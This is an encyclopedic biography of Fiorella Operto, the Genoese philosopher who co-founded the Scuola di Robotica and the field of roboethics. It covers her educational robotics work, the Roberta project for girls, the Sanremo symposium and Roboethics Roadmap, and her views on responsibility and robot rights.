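# Fiorella Operto (1949–2026), philosopher and co-founder of the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa

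## Who was Fiorella Operto, and what did her career consist of?

Fiorella Operto (1949–2026) was an Italian philosopher and science communicator. In 2000 she and the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio founded the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics) in Genoa, an association that spreads knowledge of robotics, mainly through education. She and Veruggio also helped to found roboethics, which they defined as the applied ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. For more than twenty years she promoted educational robotics, the use of robot kits and programmable robots to teach science, technology and other subjects. In *Fiorella Operto (1949-2026)* (2026), the European robotics association euRobotics called her "a prominent and much-admired figure in Italian robotics education".

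Operto came to robotics late, from publishing. She was a professional explainer of science who settled on robotics, and most of her work at the school makes more sense given that background.

### Training and work in publishing

Operto said that her father taught her the physical sciences from an early age and that she chose the humanities as her field of study and her profession. She gave this account in an online dialogue for a Milan foundation concerned with responsibility in innovation (Operto, Borrello and Correale Santacroce, 2004).

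She left little else on record about her studies. Career notes published during her lifetime begin with "philosophy studies" and then move to her first jobs, with no university, year or degree. Fondazione Bassetti (2008), which hosted the dialogue, introduced her as a scholar of the philosophy of science and of science ethics. This is a slight clue to what she studied, though it may better describe her work in 2008.

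After her studies, Operto worked for an American publisher and then for an Italian one, as she told the Italian online magazine Dols in an undated interview. At the Italian publisher she helped to start a series of popular science books, which Fondazione Bassetti identified as "I Dialoghi" (The Dialogues), published by Di Renzo. She and the foundation both said that she contributed to the series' birth, while Citemos' *Fiorella Operto*, a short curriculum vitae from 2017, lists her as a co-founder.

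The work consisted largely of long interviews. She told Dols that she had spent several days with the astrophysicist Margherita Hack and with Dennis Sciama, one of the founders of modern cosmology. In Jerusalem she interviewed Jacob Bekenstein, who helped to found the thermodynamics of black holes, and heard the poet Yehuda Amichai read in Hebrew. Max Perutz, the Nobel laureate in chemistry, told her about the more than ten years he had spent at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge working out the structure of haemoglobin from X-ray diffraction. She also met the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the historian of medicine Mirko Grmek. She gave no dates for these meetings, but the medievalist Georges Duby, who received her when he was already very ill, died in December 1996, so she was doing this work by the mid-1990s at the latest, in her forties.

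### What she thought art could do for science

Operto worked with laboratories and research centres in Europe and the United States, on the principle that research and the popularisation of its results should go together. According to Citemos, she wanted to reach non-specialists through any suitable form, including novels, theatre, film, documentaries, music and advertisements, as long as the information was factual and precise.

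It is harder to tell how much of this she produced herself, because the descriptions don't give titles. In the 2004 dialogue she mentioned one work without naming it. She had seen *Copenhagen*, Michael Frayn's play about the physicists Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, and it had inspired her to try something similar about another science, though she did not know whether she had been as successful.

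The same dialogue is the best evidence of what she expected from art. Gian Maria Borrello, who had invited her after reading her material for a conference on roboethics, asked her whether robotics is an art. Without quite answering, she described robotics as a new science, though she conceded that not everybody would call it one. It had come out of mechanics, electronics, computing and artificial intelligence, and drew on fields as distant as anthropology and industrial design. In her view, nobody could yet foresee which of its applications would succeed, and this uncertainty allowed such different specialists to meet in the field. She wrote that the artistic spirit often "combines" the unpredictable, in the chemist's sense of the word.

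Much of her side of the exchange is quotation. She pasted in a long passage about the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, who had asked how far a sense of order and pattern guides scientists in their work. A week later she recommended the autobiography of Roald Hoffmann, a chemist who also publishes poetry and who denies that scientists see deeper into nature than poets do. She admitted that she had no gift for synthesis and would rather add wood to the fire. In the summary that Fondazione Bassetti published that May, Borrello conceded that the wealth of ideas had made the conversation somewhat less coherent. It would therefore be a mistake to draw a theory of art from it.

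Operto was more definite about practical matters. During the dialogue she attended a European Commission conference in Genoa on modern biology and its visions of humanity, where one panel discussed whether science fiction would be the mythology of science if science were a religion. She thought the organisers had wasted an excellent theme by offering only lectures, apart from one reading by the chemist and playwright Carl Djerassi and his wife. She also urged people to read *R.U.R.*, the Karel Čapek play that introduced the word "robot", in the original or in a careful summary. She found the likeness between its nightmares and those that history produced soon afterwards truly frightening.

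She made her strongest claim when Tommaso Correale Santacroce, the third participant, asked how to bring philosophers and psychologists into a team of robot builders. She replied that robots generally take their shape from their function. A machine for the sea bed will resemble a fish, in its physiology if not in its looks, and one for steep ground will have the legs of a spider. Natural evolution did much the same with human limbs, but people plan the evolution of robots to a greater degree, so she thought psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers were needed to help direct it. She had come away from the first symposium on roboethics, in January 2004, convinced that engineers alone were not equipped to deal with the relation between humanoid robots and human beings, and that the whole of society had to contribute. She already knew how to involve people outside engineering.

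### The Scuola di Robotica

From 1998 to 2004 Operto worked with the robotics department of Italy's National Research Council, the Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche, to make the new science better known and understood. She told Dols that the school was officially founded in 2000 but had already been training teachers for two years. The school's work and hers with the council therefore began at about the same time, which suggests that one grew out of the other.

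Up2Europe's *Fiorella Operto*, the school's entry on a website for organisations seeking partners in European projects, describes the school's founders as a committee of robotics scientists and humanities scholars. Veruggio fits the first group and Operto the second. The school's stated aim was to spread knowledge of robotics, and of developments in neighbouring fields from neuroscience to applied ethics, among students, teachers and the general public.

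In a 2011 interview with Correale Santacroce, Operto said the school existed to promote the aspects of robotics that it considered beneficial to society, based on the judgement of selected experts. This mission is narrower than promoting robotics in general, though it depends heavily on who selects the experts. She credited Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, with teaching her and her colleagues that society as a whole, not only laboratories, takes an active part in developing science and technology. The school therefore tried to get researchers, manufacturers, distributors, schools, the media and end users to work together.

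Most of the school's work was teaching. According to *Andrea Germinario*, Festival della Mente's note on one of its instructors, Italy's education ministry recognises the school as a training body, and its staff give courses to teachers and pupils on educational robotics and on writing software for humanoid robots. The school is based in Genoa but has worked all over Italy and in European projects. Robot@Scuola (Robot at School), which it launched in 2005 with the ministry for universities and research, involved more than a hundred schools in 15 of the country's 20 regions, by Operto's count. Other projects brought robot kits to adults, and she liked the idea of getting them into homes, where grandparents and grandchildren could use them together.

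In the Dols interview, Operto said that robots are useful for teaching because they are physical things that move about in the world, which gives a child something concrete to measure herself against. She reported that many teachers saw an advantage in the unreliability of small mobile robots, which don't behave exactly as planned because their surroundings vary in too many ways. Pupils have to write a basic program to make a robot follow a line on the floor, so they practise logical thinking and encounter the problem of control under uncertainty, and they enjoy it. She told Correale Santacroce that robots could also be used to teach literature and languages, and in artistic expression and cooperative behaviour. She argued as a practitioner, from teachers' experience rather than controlled comparisons.

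Her largest institutional project in this field was a national agreement on educational robotics, first signed on the Capitol in Rome on 16 March 2011. The idea came from a conversation between the school and the Fondazione Mondo Digitale about two years earlier, and the foundation then took it to the rest of Italian robotics. The first 35 signatories included the National Research Council, the robot maker Comau, Intel's Italian company, about a dozen universities and several schools. The agreement presented robotics as a way to address Italian problems, including unemployment, pupils dropping out of school and weak high-technology exports, and proposed to connect everything from primary schools to industry. Operto believed it was the first general national agreement of its kind. Participation was voluntary, and she described the commitment as "moral and civil", remarking that these were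 strange words nowadays. The signatories appointed a steering committee but left each member to pursue the project according to its own mission and means.

In March 2004 Borrello introduced Operto as a member of the school's governing board. She was president by 2017, according to Citemos, and probably took over well before that. She was already president when Dols interviewed her, and she said then that the school's best-known project for girls was three years old. If she was counting from early 2008, when the school formally joined the project, the interview dates from about 2011.

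### Roberta

Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute in Sankt Augustin, Germany, developed the project, Roberta, between 2002 and 2006 under the name "Roberta – girls discover robots", and adapted it for other countries in a European project that ran from October 2005 to the end of 2008. The aim was to address the shortage of women engineers by interesting schoolgirls in technology.

The courses differed from ordinary robotics lessons mainly in their choice of task. The project manager, Gabriele Thiedig, explained in the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Roberta goes to Europe* (2008) that girls in earlier courses had shown no interest in programming armoured vehicles, combat robots or football robots. So the girls programmed their robots to dance or carry out a rescue. In one demonstration, a robot ant had to mark a path to food and tell other robot ants where to find it. The participants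 worked in teams to design, build, program and test small mobile robots using Lego kits, under a teacher trained and certified by the project. The final report, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Roberta Goes EU* (2009), gives the principle behind the teaching: confidence in a subject contributes more to success than interest in it, and girls tend to have less confidence in their technical abilities than boys. The teacher therefore had to work on confidence first.

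This suited Operto's view that school and family often discourage girls' interest in science, and that women who persist then find their careers obstructed. She told Dols that in Italy Roberta taught girls as young as seven or eight the basics of design with Lego bricks, electric motors and control software. In an article for Dols on science clubs for girls, she wrote that from a certain age girls adopt the belief of those around them that women are bad at mathematics, and that somebody confirms it at the first difficulty. Boys fail too, she wrote, but their families keep giving them technical toys. Her remedy was tinkering, which meant taking things apart to see how they work and building new ones from small motors, switches and bits of old printers, with a mentor at hand who talks openly about failed experiments. She considered coding lessons important but not a replacement for work with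 materials.

She also thought that girls should have the machines to themselves for a time, without "the usual nerdy boy" helping over their shoulder. But when the University of Bremen evaluated the new Roberta centres, those outside the German-speaking countries said they could not recommend girls-only courses, because excluding boys did not seem to help. In the end, slightly more girls than boys took part. This does not flatly contradict Operto's position, because she asked for a period of separation rather than separate schooling, and she insisted that special projects for girls were not enough without the same attention in every school project and curriculum.

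The Scuola di Robotica became Italy's second regional Roberta centre on 28 February 2008, after the Pädagogisches Institut in Bolzano, which had joined in May 2006. The Genoa school was nevertheless the contact for most of the country. Operto reported on the state of the project at a workshop in Rome on 16 May 2008, where her colleague Emanuele Micheli explained the courses and teaching materials. The workshop programme, Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Roberta* (2008), listed the school as the regional centre for Italy.

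Fraunhofer IAIS counted 234 newly certified teachers, 206 courses and more than 2,800 children across the project's centres in five countries, but gave no separate figures for Italy, so it is unclear how many Italian girls took part. The evaluators reported that practically all participants in the German-speaking centres enjoyed the courses and gained self-confidence. Directors of the other centres said that some of their children could imagine a technical career. The evaluators left it to a long-term study to find out whether any of the children went on to one. Operto said of the Italian girls that it was not easy to tell yet whether "our Robertas" would become brilliant scientists.

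The work still won her a prize. On 8 September 2008, at a conference in Milan with 360 participants, she was named "Technovisionary 2008" (*Tecnovisionaria* in Italian). A jury under Roberto Vacca, a systems engineer and technology forecaster, chose a finalist for each of three conference sessions, and Operto, the finalist for women and information technology in Europe, received the most votes. According to Citemos, she won for promoting Roberta in Italy. The jury's citation, in Women&Technologies' *Award "The Technovisionaries©" 2008* (2008), is broader. It praises her efforts to draw women into science and technology, her book collections and her skill in reconciling science with the humanities, and does not mention Roberta by name. Fraunhofer IAIS also listed a "Women & Technology Award" among the project's successes, but credited it to a Roberta centre in Rome. Its own list of centres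 included none in Rome, so this is almost certainly Operto's prize with the wrong city.

### Later posts and death

By 2017 Operto had held several posts in European and Italian robotics education. According to euRobotics, she was "for many years" the Italian coordinator of European Robotics Week, an annual programme of public events that began in 2011. She also coordinated one of euRobotics' topic groups, though the association did not specify which one or when. In 2017 Citemos listed her as a member of the high-level advisory board of the European Centre for Women and Technology, to which the Scuola di Robotica also belonged, and as ambassador for the 2016–17 Italian edition of the NAO Challenge, a school competition using the small humanoid robot NAO. As part of her work in roboethics, she sat on the board of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics.

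Several of these posts overlapped with the school's own work. Up2Europe lists the school, too, as national coordinator of the robotics week, and also as national organiser of the NAO Challenge and regional partner of the FIRST LEGO League, an international contest for children. It is therefore difficult to separate Operto's part in each from her colleagues'. Stefania Operto, who has also worked with the school, is easily mistaken for her.

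Her later work focused more on people whom technology tends to overlook. She had told Dols that her dream was to extend the Roberta experiments to children in poor outlying districts, for whom studying was "a dream, not a punishment". In *Roboable project* (2019), Pedemonte and Operto proposed an educational game for what they called weak users, which would also include therapeutic and rehabilitative content. Filippo Bogliolo, a colleague at the school, recalled in a tribute translated by euRobotics that she had spoken with Nobel laureates and with homeless people and had organised missions in Nepal, and would then pick up the phone to deal with the small problems of the day. He also remembered her teaching her colleagues to make wonders out of humble, recycled materials.

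She was still working in her seventies. In August 2022 she edited *Bruno Siciliano* (Operto, 2022) for the school's news pages. It is an English version of a newspaper piece in which Siciliano, a Naples roboticist, called for reflection on the limits of technical progress. It is uncertain whether she was still president when she died, since euRobotics remembered her as co-founder and national coordinator and gave no current title.

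The date of her death is uncertain too. In an obituary dated 1 June 2026, euRobotics wrote that it had learnt of her death "last month", so she probably died in May or shortly before, at the age of 76 or 77.

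## What part did she play in founding roboethics?

Operto helped organise the meeting that launched roboethics and co-wrote several of the texts that defined it, but she did not coin the word. According to her 2017 curriculum vitae, from Citemos, she worked alongside Veruggio in 2004 to promote the idea, a more modest claim than "co-founder". Beyond that, it is hard to say who did what, because most accounts of the founding come from Veruggio or the school he and Operto founded.

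### The word and the Sanremo symposium

Veruggio usually said that the word "roboethics" dated from 2002. He gave that year in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) and again in a conference paper from the same year, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, where he wrote that he had coined the term himself. In a 2015 lecture, *Roboetica*, he also dated his definition of the field to 2002. Others repeat the date, including Pransky in *The Pransky interview*, but she was interviewing him. The evidence for 2002 is therefore essentially his own word, given some years later.

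Others also helped found roboethics. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) describes how José María Galván, a theologian in Rome, and Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, developed what they called technoethics. Galván presented it at a workshop on humanoid robots in Japan in 2001. Both men's institutions then joined the Scuola di Robotica in organising the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held at Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. The organisers officially proposed the word "roboethics" there.

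About a hundred experts attended the symposium, according to a later press release, Festival della Scienza's *Anteprima di Ciao Robot* (2007). The school's own concluding report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), describes Veruggio's role but does not name Operto. He spoke at the press conference in the Senate building in Rome nine days earlier, opened the symposium as the school's president, and read out a telegram from the President of the Republic.

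In Veruggio and Operto's published dialogue, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (2010), Operto named Veruggio and herself as the organisers of the symposium, in collaboration with roboticists and scholars of the humanities. Three academics from outside the school, Fossa, Schiaffonati and Tamburrini, also credit the symposium to both in *Automi e persone* (2021), an Italian introduction to the ethics of AI and robotics. Guglielmo Tamburrini was in a position to know, since he had followed the debate from early on and is quoted in the Roadmap. The biography attached to Veruggio's 2022 talk, *Twenty Years of Roboethics*, says he organised the symposium and mentions nobody else, while Pransky calls him its General Chair. These accounts are compatible with Operto's, since a general chair can have a co-organiser, but anyone who read only his biographies would not learn that she had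 been involved.

At the closing round table, Henrik Christensen, coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), suggested a workshop. Kazuo Tanie, president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, suggested a committee. The society set up the committee later that year, with Tanie, Dario and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin as its members, and they organised a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005. Veruggio (2010), in *Roboethics*, described its purpose as helping the society develop shared tools for handling new ethical issues.

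Operto does not seem to have sat on this committee. In the 2010 dialogue, she listed its co-chairs as Atsuo Takanishi, Matthias Scheutz and Veruggio. Her documented contribution to the IEEE's work is a talk at its roboethics workshop in Rome in April 2007. The slides, in *The Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio and Operto, 2007), carry both her name and Veruggio's.

### The Genoa workshop and the Roadmap

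In 2005 EURON funded a Research Atelier on roboethics. The Scuola di Robotica had proposed it with Sant'Anna and LAAS, a French systems laboratory, and coordinated it. Veruggio expected it to meet in Rome that October, but it met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006.

The organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the subject, their "cross-cultural attitude" and their interest in applied ethics, and settled the programme with them by email. Each participant had to prepare a major contribution in their own field and a few more on other topics, which could fall outside it. Veruggio had wanted a survey of the main ethical paradigms in different cultures and religions, and a "Rosetta Stone" of guidelines adjusted to each. The Roadmap lists issues on which cultures differ, such as privacy and the definition of a human being, but it doesn't provide those guidelines.

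The first release for comment, version 1.1, appeared in July 2006 as a 42-page document marked for restricted circulation. According to its introduction, more than 50 scientists and technologists contributed. In his conference paper, Veruggio used the same number for the contributors and, in the conclusion, for people who had expressed an interest in commenting on the text after the workshop, so it is unclear how many people attended the workshop in Genoa.

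It is also unclear how much of the Roadmap Operto wrote. The cover names the school as coordinator and lists only Veruggio beneath it. A note on the last page names the school as editor, which could mean she did a great deal of work or rather little. In the conference paper, Veruggio thanked her for her "invaluable contribution to the Roboethics endeavor" but did not describe it.

### The joint paper of December 2006

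Operto is, however, named as co-author of *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), the paper in the *International Review of Information Ethics* that made the Roadmap's reasoning widely available. Much of its text matches Veruggio's conference paper word for word, but it omits the chapter on humanoid robots and the remark about who coined the term. The joint paper is good evidence that Operto held these positions but does little to show which ones she thought of first.

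The paper predicted that robotics would come under ethical scrutiny, as nuclear physics and bioengineering already had. It called for the debate to start early, so that roboticists would not have to discover their ethics "under the pressure of grievous events". It recommended the precautionary principle, under which people should guard against a threatened harm even before science has fully established the cause, but added that precaution should not paralyse research.

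They then described four views of what a robot is:

- Robots are only machines, however sophisticated. They will never have consciousness, free will or more autonomy than the designer put in, and roboethics resembles the professional ethics of any engineer.
- Robots have an ethical dimension. Galván's argument is that technology is one of the ways in which human beings differ from animals, so a humanoid robot, like language, is a symbolic device through which people extend themselves and can do good.
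- Robots are moral agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that a thing can do good or evil, or suffer it, without having a mind, free will or responsibility. He calls this "mind-less morality".
- Robots are a new species in the making. J. Storrs Hall expects people to build machines that surpass them morally as well as intellectually, and thinks people will be better for having done so.

These views overlap. Someone could believe that robots are mere machines and still accept Floridi's point, since he does not require an inner life for moral agency. The important difference is who is responsible. On the first view, only people are. Floridi allows that a robot's action may be evil without the robot being to blame, so someone still has to work out who is. Hall's position has the most radical consequence, that people might one day have reason to defer to a machine's moral judgement. Veruggio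 and Operto did not choose among the four, but their decision about what to study fits the first best.

They limited the Roadmap to about ten years ahead, as far as they thought they could reasonably forecast from the robotics of the time. They therefore considered it premature to discuss consciousness, free will and emotions in robots, and did not examine whether people should avoid treating robots as slaves or owe them rights. For the same reason, they wrote about "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users" rather than an artificial ethics for the robot. They thought military robots, terrorism and implants in the human body were urgent enough to come first. This caution seems slightly inconsistent with their opening page, where they forecast that humanity would live alongside "the first alien intelligence" it had ever met.

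They called the Roadmap an "open work", which parliaments, laboratories, industry, schools and the media should help to revise. It was not a survey of robotics or a guide to ethics in science, because robotics was changing almost daily and other bodies were already mapping it. It did not offer a list of questions with answers, since there were no easy answers, or a declaration of principles, since nobody had given the people in Genoa the authority to draw one up. In practice the Roadmap is more prescriptive than this description suggests. Its chapter on humanoids, for example, recommends that robots carry serial numbers and something like an aircraft's black box.

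The paper also reports three attitudes to ethics that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui had found among roboticists in the debates at Sanremo. Some considered their work strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others were interested in short-term questions of good and bad, and wanted robots to help people and respect social conventions. A third group had long-term concerns, such as the digital divide, and wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones. Veruggio's 2005 account had included the criticism that "good" and "bad" in the short-term attitude are the contemporary values of industrialised countries, but the joint paper leaves this out.

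Operto found the scheme useful and repeated it almost word for word in an interview with Hankins (2008). The scheme can't show how common each attitude was, because it is one observer's reading of a two-day symposium on ethics, which people with no interest in the subject had little reason to attend.

The paper claims that machines in Japanese mythology are always friendly and beneficial, whereas European literature keeps returning to the rebellious automaton. This contrast is very broad and the paper cites nothing for it, so it deserves more suspicion.

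### A robot for the elderly

The Roadmap sorts robots into eight fields, from factories to toys, and lists benefits, problems and recommendations for each. Robots that look after old people appear in more than one field. The entry on home robots describes assistants that are always available, reliable and able to give physical support. The expected benefits are a better quality of life and more safety. The listed risks are addiction to the technology, loss of privacy, psychological problems, unpredictable behaviour because the machine learns, and unclear liability when something goes wrong. The entry recommends updating safety standards, making laws that take account of privacy in "intelligent" homes, and monitoring the mental health of lonely people cared for by machines. The health-care entry also lists a more independent life as a possible benefit, and cost and dependability as concerns.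 It proposes a joint committee with specialists in bioethics.

This is a sensible checklist, but it does not weigh its items against each other. A designer could not learn from the entry how much loss of privacy a safer home is worth, or who should watch over lonely people.

In the 2010 dialogue the two authors went further on personal robots. Veruggio started from the rights at stake: dignity, privacy, and the principle that people must rank above machines in the chain of control. He took dignity to imply that no machine should harm a person. That requires a robot that is dependable, which is difficult if it learns, and that an ill-intentioned person cannot take over. Designers should therefore make sure investigators can identify the robot and trace its decisions afterwards. He also worried that old people would lose human relationships.

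Operto then added a point that is absent from the Roadmap's entries on home and care robots. The makers of "social" robots give them faces, gestures and apparent emotions, often based on stereotypes of gender, race and class. She wanted designers to consider these stereotypes and avoid them where possible. By her argument, a care robot built to act like a stereotypical nurse would be ethically flawed even if it never hurt anyone. This is one of the few ideas in the joint work that is clearly hers, and it fits her long effort to get girls into engineering.

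### The dispute with machine ethics

All this advice is for people. Machine ethics tries to build moral rules or moral judgement into machines themselves, and it starts from cases like this: an old man falls, is not badly hurt, and orders his robot not to call his daughter. The robot will either obey or make the call, and its designers may never have thought of the case. Hall, whom Veruggio quoted at length in 2005, argued that people should give their machines consciences wherever they can. On this view, an ethics for designers leaves open the central question of how an autonomous machine should decide.

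The Roadmap itself concedes that a robot that learns may behave in ways its designers cannot predict. This makes the objection harder to dismiss, because conscientious designers are not enough in that case.

Veruggio and Operto knew this literature and replied in one sentence that unless roboethics first took deep root in society, the premises for putting an artificial ethics into robots' control systems would be missing. That order of work is reasonable. Without public discussion, a programmer who writes a rule for overriding an old man's wishes will probably take it from their own preferences or from the company's lawyers.

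But the reply doesn't settle the problem. Manufacturers won't wait for society to finish its discussion, and a robot that always obeys is also following a rule that somebody chose. The Roadmap offers a partial solution by recommending that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. That may work in a hospital, but not for an old man alone at night, who has no operator.

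Veruggio later became more open to the rival approach. In his 2015 lecture he separated three things that people tend to confuse. Roboethics proper is human applied ethics. Robot ethics, or machine ethics, is the code of conduct that designers build into a robot, and roboethics must supply its content. "Robot's ethics" would be the morality of a hypothetical robot with a conscience and real freedom of choice, and only such a robot could be a moral agent. By 2022 Veruggio wanted social robots to be built, if possible, with some ability to make ethical, legal and social distinctions, which is close to what the machine ethicists had asked for.

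When Operto discussed the scope of roboethics in 2010, she said it was "not born without parents". She said it took its principles from established applied ethics, and that computer ethics and bioethics had already investigated many of its problems, including addiction, the digital divide and accountability for autonomous systems. The Roadmap gives two reasons for giving the field its own name: naming things makes them real to people, and "roboethics" recalls bioethics.

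### Committees and the handbook

In these years, Operto often served publicly as an organiser and moderator. The clearest example is "Robotics: A New Science", an international symposium held in Rome on 20 February 2008 at the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences. The official programme, Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *Robotics* (2008), lists her on the nine-member organising committee with Veruggio, Dario and Bruno Siciliano. Veruggio gave the lecture on roboethics, and Operto chaired the general discussion that closed the day.

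The division had been similar the previous October, when the school previewed *Ciao Robot*, its documentary on the birth of roboethics, in Sanremo. The Festival della Scienza press release described Veruggio as the originator of roboethics and listed Operto on the panel about robots in schools.

She still spoke for the field. Before the Lincei meeting, she told Hankins that roboticists had to stop worshipping technological gadgets and face the world's difficulties, and she cited the IEEE committee as proof of growing interest in roboethics. Reflecting afterwards in *Robotics. A new science* (Operto, 2008), she wrote that roboethics had become a useful cultural tool "only four years after its birth". She was counting from the public event she had helped organise in Sanremo, not from 2002, when Veruggio coined the term.

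Her most lasting credit is probably the chapter on roboethics in the *Springer Handbook of Robotics*, a standard reference work that Siciliano edited with Oussama Khatib. Veruggio and Operto wrote it, as chapter 64, for the first edition in 2008. The American roboticist George Bekey joined them for the second edition, and the new version, *Roboethics* (Veruggio, Operto and Bekey, 2016), runs to 26 pages. The 2006 paper has also entered the teaching literature, as the opening of the part on robot ethics in the collection *Machine ethics and robot ethics*.

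Operto later sat on the executive board of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, chaired the board when the foundation started in December 2015 (Parkin, 2015, *Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy*). He and Aimee van Wynsberghe had founded it with more than 20 scholars, writers and roboticists (Sauer, 2016, *ICRAC and the responsible robotics revolution*). Citemos lists Operto as a board member in 2017 but does not say when she joined, so it is unclear whether she was among the founders.

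### Roboethics in the 2020s

The concerns raised in 2004 are now ordinary academic subjects, though often under other names. Fossa and colleagues recall Sanremo as an Italian initiative of clear international importance, but they call their own field the ethics of AI and robotics and divide it by use, with chapters on self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, social robots and robots in education. They report that Italian universities have introduced courses on it, including some for engineers. Their closing chapter includes machine ethics, which the 2006 paper had put off. The word "roboethics" also now has a broader meaning. IRI's *Outreach initiative*, from a university robotics institute, describes three lines of research under that name and calls only the study of human conduct roboethics "in the strict sense".

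Veruggio said in 2022 that evaluators of European and international projects now count roboethics among their criteria. But he had also reported that the European Commission already required an ethical review of sensitive research proposals in 2005, so it is difficult to tell how much of the practice is due to roboethics. He also conceded that trials of social robots were still not continuous enough to yield acceptable models. In May 2024, Robotics & Automation News covered a report from Robotics4EU, an EU-funded project on responsible robotics. Its main author, Jovita Tautkevičiūtė, praised the EU's commitment to responsible technology but still asked for methods, tools and incentives to put it into practice.

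## What did she argue about robots, responsibility and weapons?

Operto set out her views mostly in short pieces for general readers and rarely defended a claim at length. She repeatedly argued that people are responsible for what robots do, and that view has held up well, better than her dismissal of robot rights. Her argument about weapons is a good case for regulating them, but the case for banning them also requires Veruggio's arguments.

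### Why engineers needed outsiders

At the Sanremo symposium, robot builders, above all from Japan and the United States, worried about relations between humanoid robots and people as a practical problem. This led Operto to the view that engineers alone could not handle those relations. On 1 April 2004, in an online dialogue she conducted with colleagues, she concluded that, "very practically", the whole of society had to contribute.

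Her premise supports only part of this conclusion. Engineers who know too little psychology or ethics can hire psychologists and philosophers, as she recommended two weeks later, without giving everybody a say. Borrello raised this difficulty the next day, when he asked how much weight to give the opinions of people outside robotics, which often rest on something they cannot put into words. Her next entry addressed a different question.

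Operto (2018) gave a better reason in *Elementi di roboetica*. She argued that without a shared ethics, each researcher in a field must decide alone whether to continue sensitive work or stop, and she asked whether that decision should be left to one person's conscience or to institutions. She quoted Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, who did not know whether society would accept self-driving cars that were 10 per cent more reliable than human drivers or would insist on cars ten times more reliable. He was also not sure that technologists should answer that question. Operto's argument holds even if engineers are well informed, because knowing everything about his cars would not give Pratt the authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

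### A new science with an old stigma

Operto called robotics a new science because of its goal. In May 2008 she wrote that building a mechanical replica of a biological organism takes a leap beyond the sum of the skills involved, and so requires a new scientific paradigm. She admitted that whether robotics is a new science was still an open question. An ambitious goal does not by itself make a field a science, and she named no method or body of findings unique to robotics.

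By 2010 she had an explanation for why roboticists themselves hesitated. In the joint interview with Veruggio, she said that an "inferiority complex" prevents some engineers from attributing universal value to their work. She traced it to the ancient contempt for manual labour, as described by the historian of science Paolo Rossi. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles says that nobody would let a daughter marry a builder of machines. Aristotle excluded mechanical workers from citizenship and thought they differed from slaves only in serving many people instead of one. Rossi had made these points in a lecture at her school's 2006 workshop in Genoa, so she was probably repeating what she had heard there.

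She offered no evidence that modern engineers feel inferior, or that they inherited the feeling from Athens. Veruggio's next answer also complicates her case. He quoted the engineer Ove Arup, who said that engineering is not a science but closer to an art, because its problems have many solutions and the engineer must find a good one. If Arup was right, engineers can be proud of their work without calling it a science.

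Also, the name above an answer shows who endorsed it, but not always who thought of it. In February 2008 Operto told Hankins that roboticists "should get a sense of their creative potential" and recognise how much their scientific work mattered. Veruggio gave the same sentence as his own in 2010. Operto's 2018 article in turn reused his 2010 comparison between roboticists and the eighteenth-century researchers who had to free electromagnetism from magic. They evidently worked from shared text.

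### Words for machines

In her May 2008 essay, Operto blamed much of the confusion about robots on vocabulary. People use "intelligence", "autonomy", "consciousness" and "learning", words whose meanings vary with context. An engineer may call a machine autonomous because it runs without an operator, while the public takes this to mean that it has a will of its own. Speakers at every conference also brought up the Golem or Frankenstein. She thought the result was a "frankly ridiculous" debate about the rights of robots, while far more serious problems, such as robots in warfare, received no attention.

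Her other premise was that robots do not have emotions, fall in love or suffer as people do. Computers will never evolve to resemble living beings, she wrote, because their origin, physical structure and intelligence are profoundly different. She still found robots interesting. In her view, a service robot with ultrasound and infrared sensors perceives the world in a way no human ever will, but it will never dream of becoming a boy, as Pinocchio did.

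In 2010 Veruggio turned the point about vocabulary into a proposal that writers mark a machine's properties with a star, so that humans have intelligence and robots have "intelligence star". He meant the star to block the fallacy that because dogs have four legs, anything with four legs is a dog. But the notation could not settle whether a machine's starred properties might one day matter morally.

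Operto herself sometimes used the sort of language she had warned against. She told Dols, probably in about 2011, that robots were no longer only technological objects but increasingly "subjects" with the capacity to decide. In the same interview she described Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being, as a literary image. She expected it to take years of effort to persuade people that the use of robots needs real rules.

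By 2018 she was strict again. In an article, she described what she called a robotics ideology, a layer of myth that the public mistakes for the real machines, much as people once confused chemistry with alchemy. Its myths included the robot that "decides" or "feels emotions" and, more flatteringly, the robot that reasons almost perfectly. She observed that everyday experience contradicts this last myth, since digital machines have bugs and break down when people most need them. Yet she began the article by announcing the first alien intelligence in history.

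### Robot rights

Operto's case against discussing robot rights rests on a claim about what robots are and a claim about priorities. The American philosopher David Gunkel disputes the reasoning behind the first claim. In his 2018 book *Robot Rights*, he separated whether robots can have rights from whether they should. He also doubted that moral status should depend on inner properties such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, which nobody can observe directly in another being, and proposed starting from how people encounter and respond to others. On his view, even if Operto was right that robots do not suffer, the question of their rights would remain open. Floridi's "mind-less morality", which Operto and Veruggio had described in 2006, takes a similar approach.

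One can also agree with her that suffering is what counts and still think the word "never" was too strong. She argued from the differences between robots and humans, but these show only that a robot's inner life, if it ever had one, would be unlike a human being's. She was almost certainly right about the robots of 2008, but the differences do not rule out an inner life in later ones.

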